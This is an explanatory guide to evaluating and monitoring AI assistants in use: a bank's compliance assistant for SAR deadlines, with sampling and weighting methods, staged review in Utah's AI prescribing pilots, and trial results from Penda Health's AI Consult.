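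The SAR question came from the release test, and the maintainers have now studied it closely, so it no longer belongs in the held-out set. They can keep it as a regression test, which checks that an old error has not returned.

### Joining the two halves of the deadline rule

The maintainers change the bank's software to split regulations only between paragraphs, so that the 30-day rule, the extension, the 60-day limit and the telephone call are in one passage. Repeating a few sentences at the boundaries would be simpler, but it would miss exceptions that come further down. The model still receives the same total amount of text.

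A colleague outside the team chooses 120 held-out questions. In 20 of them, the old passages separated a rule from its exception or limit, and these are the targets. The controls are 40 questions on other deadlines, whose rules already reached the model whole, and 60 on other subjects. Officers mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The invented results show how many answers had no critical failure:

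| Questions | First run | Null run | Joined passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| 40 other deadlines | 37 | 36 | 33 |
| 60 other subjects | 54 | 55 | 55 |

The repair worked on the target answers. Compared with the null run, ten improved and one got worse. If the repair had no effect, each of those 11 answers would be as likely to get worse as to improve, and a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

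On the other deadline questions, four answers got worse and one improved. That could easily be chance, but the failures are critical and few enough to read. Three of the four come from questions about two rules at once, such as when to file a report and how long to keep it. The logs show that the longer passage on the first rule left no room for the passage on the second.

The maintainers therefore raise the limit on how much text the model receives. They test this change separately, with joined passages in both the null run and the new version. They have read the failed controls, so their colleague supplies new questions. Seven of the 40 other deadline answers improve and none get worse, while the targets stay the same. The bank keeps both changes.

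The maintainers also ask the original SAR question 30 times, and every answer meets C1, C2 and C4. The failure rate for that exact wording is probably below 10%.

The assistant may still make up a limit when a passage is missing, so the maintainers add an instruction to the system prompt: "If the passages do not give a deadline or its limit, say so and refer the officer to the SAR team." To test it, they remove the relevant passage from one set of questions and leave it in another. The assistant should refer officers to the team in the first set and answer normally in the second. If it also refers questions it can answer, the maintainers need to reword the instruction before the new version goes back to the full release test.

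## Review after release and results from live use

Even if the repaired assistant passes the release test, reviewers have to keep grading a share of its live answers. The test covered 460 questions that the bank had chosen. Once the bank's officers start relying on the assistant, they will ask different questions in their own words, and some of the rules will change.

### Random and targeted samples

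A random sample gives every live answer the same chance of review, so its failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all answers. In a targeted sample, reviewers choose answers they expect to contain errors, such as those that drew complaints or concern filing deadlines. They find more errors for the same amount of work, but the sample's failure rate is higher than the rate among all answers. Complaints also miss errors that users don't notice, such as a wrong deadline that a compliance officer believes.

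The bank can use both kinds if it weights the results. Suppose officers ask 2,000 questions in a month. The bank puts each answer into exactly one group, and reviewers choose answers at random from each group.

| Group | Answers | Graded | Critical failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 40 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| High-risk topics, no complaint | 160 | 80 | 4 | 8 |
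| Everything else | 1,800 | 90 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 210 | 17 | 40 |

Reviewers graded one in 20 of the ordinary answers, so the failure they found there counts as 20. The formula is:

*estimated failure rate = sum over groups of (answers in the group × share of graded answers that failed) ÷ all answers*

This gives 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%. Pooling the marks would give 17 ÷ 210, or 8.1%, which is four times too high. The pooled figure also changes whenever the bank changes its reviewing habits. If reviewers graded 180 ordinary answers next month and found two failures, the pooled rate would fall to 6%, while the weighted estimate would stay at 2%.

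The weighted estimate is unbiased but rough. Half of it comes from a single failure, and one failure in 90 answers is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6% in that group. To narrow the range, reviewers would have to grade more ordinary answers, most of which will be fine. If a question has no rubric of its own, the reviewer should look up the rule before reading the answer.

### When to grade again

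Some events call for more than the monthly sample.

| Event | What to grade |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version of the model | The full release test, before the bank switches |
| A law or guideline changes | Test questions on that rule, and live answers given since the change |
| New documents enter the corpus | Questions for which retrieval now selects different passages, and some controls |
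| Officers start asking about something new | A fresh random sample on that topic |
| A critical failure turns up in live use | Recent answers that relied on the same rule or passage |

A change in what users ask about can raise the failure rate even if the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose 8% of its answers about postponed filing deadlines are unsafe, compared with 1% of its other answers. If questions about postponements rise from 2% of the total to 20%, the overall rate rises from 1.1% to 2.4%. The bank can detect this change by counting questions by topic each month.

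### Dating and retiring criteria

Each criterion needs a start date, a source and the name of the person who will check it next. An end date is harder to set than it looks. For FinCEN's postponement of November 2026, for example, the bank's expert adds this criterion:

> The answer gives 30 December 2026 as the deadline for a report that FinCEN's postponement covers.

This criterion applies to answers given from 24 November, the date of FinCEN's notice. If the assistant told an officer on 20 November that a report was due on 9 December, the answer was right at the time and keeps its mark. The bank may still want to tell the officer about the extra time.

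The criterion's end date should refer to when the report was due, whatever the date of the question. In March, an officer might ask whether a report due on 9 December and filed on 22 December was late. The correct answer would still depend on the postponement, so the criterion should not expire on 30 December.

Once such questions stop coming, the expert can retire the criterion by leaving it out of new rubrics but keeping its text, dates and marks. If the bank deleted it, nobody could later explain why an answer had passed. Retiring the criterion also changes the total points, so the bank should recalculate old scores without it before comparing them with new ones.

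### Reducing review in stages in Utah

Checking every answer is safest but expensive, so an organisation may want to check fewer as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The state's signed *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and states that doing so is not an endorsement.

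The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ASCO AI in Oncology's news report *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe the stages differently.

| Stage | News report on Nolla | State's account of such pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
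| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians audit at least 10% monthly, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

The agreement makes the safety protocol in its Schedule B binding, so the details in that protocol are the ones that apply to Nolla. Both accounts have the same basic order, in which physicians first approve prescriptions, then check them afterwards, and finally check only some.

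According to the state, before a pilot can move to the second stage, it must have treated enough patients, physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed a single "hard stop" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are conditions, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that require the system to block the request or pass it to a person. They are a separate requirement, like the bank's gate, because a system that missed every pregnancy could still reach 95% agreement if few of its patients were pregnant. The company must report any severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full review.

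The 95% threshold is not very demanding. Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes another Utah pilot, which uses Legion Health's chatbot and requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements.

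#### What the samples can detect

If physicians found no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 600 patients without one, the upper limit would be 0.5%.

Suppose the AI later issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians audit a random 100. If 5% are wrong, the audit is more than 99% likely to include at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the audit has a 10% chance of including it, and the chance that a year of monthly audits includes at least one is still only 72%. The audit is good at detecting common problems but poor at finding rare ones, which is why the state also requires a review of every reported adverse event.

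Auditing more cases wouldn't reveal every kind of error. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the reviewing physician reads the same incomplete record as the AI. A skin reaction may appear after the review. Physicians would also have to sample refusals to find patients whom the system wrongly turned away, because an audit of issued prescriptions doesn't include them.

A total can also hide how few cases some categories have. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, originally required 250 prescriptions in total before moving to its second phase. Most of those could have been for blood pressure, with hardly any for asthma. The state changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines.

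Agreement rates also don't measure how much of the work a system completes. Doctronic has said that its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time, but the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, according to state data described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The state's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, is more informative about the disagreements because it includes Doctronic's rating of the medical risk of each one. Doctronic rated none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

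#### Applying this to the bank

Utah's draft law of 24 November 2026 defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under that definition, even a physician's careful check of a prescription the next day doesn't count.

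Review after release can still prevent harm if it finishes before the harm occurs. An officer who receives the wrong SAR deadline probably won't miss the real one for weeks, so a colleague who checks the answer the next morning can correct it in time. But if an answer advises telling the customer about the report, the officer could do so within the hour. The bank could therefore move deadline questions to next-day review fairly early, and keep checking answers about customer contact before officers see them. Each topic should advance separately, as Utah's medicine groups do.

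### Expert grades at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has published unusually detailed results from live use. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read a clinician's notes during a visit and point out possible mistakes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship.

In the tool's first version, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team then graded the tool's advice in 100 random cases, from 1 for actively harmful to 5 for outstanding. The team found no unsafe advice and gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes. It couldn't grade the remaining case because the notes had too little detail.

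Despite these grades, clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and reviewers noted many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct, useful advice. Penda therefore made the second version, from January 2025, run automatically as the clinician fills in the record. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark means there is advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red mark means there is advice the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

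Penda made two further changes after testing revealed problems that experts would have missed if they had graded only the text of the advice. Penda had first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it. Early versions gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories. The warnings were reasonable, but following them all would have changed how the clinics worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

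*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the second version, across 15 clinics. Independent physicians checked the visit records for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing investigations | 10% | 27.8 |
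| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. In the AI group, the share of visits where the first result was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

These improvements are substantial, but the physicians saw only the written records, so some of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better care, particularly for patient histories. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

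Automated grading made the tool look more effective than physician grading did. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors and 19% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, while physicians found 13% and 16% fewer. An organisation that used only the automated grades would have overestimated the benefit, especially for treatment.

Patients' own reports showed a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

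### A trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda that tested outcomes more directly. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged which patients had experienced treatment failure within 14 days.

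An AI support tool improved clinicians' decisions and notes in a primary care trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. However, the medical outlet ReachMD reported that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. Antibiotic-related costs were lower in the AI group.

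This result leaves open whether the tool helped or harmed patients. If the two groups were about equal in size, the rates are compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The true range is probably wider, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement in a setting like this.

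Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that advice experts rate highly can improve clinicians' decisions. They do not show whether it also improves patients' health. When only about one patient in 50 has a treatment failure, even considerably better decisions can change the outcome for only a few people.

### Morgan Stanley's advisers

Grades led to changes in Morgan Stanley's assistant for financial advisers, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from the companies involved. According to OpenAI, which supplied the model, advisers and prompt engineers graded the assistant's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the team used the grades to refine its prompts. The team later added tests of translations and worked with OpenAI to improve retrieval as the document collection grew.

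A Morgan Stanley executive says in the same account that the bank went from answering 7,000 questions to effectively answering any question from 100,000 documents. This describes a wider scope, but the first number counts questions, the second counts documents, and neither measures how often answers were wrong. To show that the grading helped, the bank would need to publish experts' grades of answers to the same kind of questions before and after each change. It would need further evidence to show that advisers gave clients better advice.

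### Why better answers may not lead to better outcomes

An answer affects the outcome only if someone acts on it and would otherwise have done something else. Suppose a new version of the bank's assistant raises the share of correct answers from 80% to 90%. If officers follow its advice 60% of the time, at most six more decisions in 100 will be correct. If officers would have found the right deadline anyway in four of those six cases, the gain is two.

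Users can also leave out facts about the case. Reviewers grade the answer to the question as the user wrote it, so they can mark an answer correct even though it is wrong for the actual case. Adding the missing fact to a test question makes reviewers' marks more consistent, but the test then can't detect this problem.

Accepting bad advice is harder to detect than ignoring good advice. Penda's reviewers could compare a clinician's notes from before and after the feedback and see when nothing had changed. But if an officer accepts a wrong deadline, the record looks normal because it contains a question, a confident answer and a matching calendar entry. Some of the errors that remain after an assistant improves may also be the most plausible ones, and officers who have seen hundreds of good answers might check less. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that halving wrong answers will halve late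 reports.

The bank can measure something closer to the outcome by grading the decisions its staff make as well as the assistant's answers. Late filings are probably too rare to show whether one version of the assistant is better than another, but every question about a suspicious activity report (SAR) should lead someone to put a filing deadline in their calendar, and an officer can check that date against the case file. A law firm could check whether its lawyers filed the right document in the right court, and a security team could check whether it isolated the right machine. In each case, the reviewer should work out the correct decision before seeing what the AI advised.

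Suppose the bank checks 40 SAR deadlines and finds that the assistant's answer was correct in 39 cases, but the officer entered the correct date in only 36. The four wrong dates have different causes:

- In one case, the assistant gave the wrong limit and the officer accepted it.
- In two cases, the officer said there was no suspect, although the case file named one. The assistant correctly gave the 60-day limit for the question, but the bank had only 30 days.
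- In one case, the officer ignored a correct answer and relied on memory.

Only the first case would have failed the rubric. For the two cases with a suspect, the bank could have the assistant read the suspect field in the case file instead of relying on the officer's question. For the officer who relied on memory, the bank could have software enter the date directly and require a written reason for any change.
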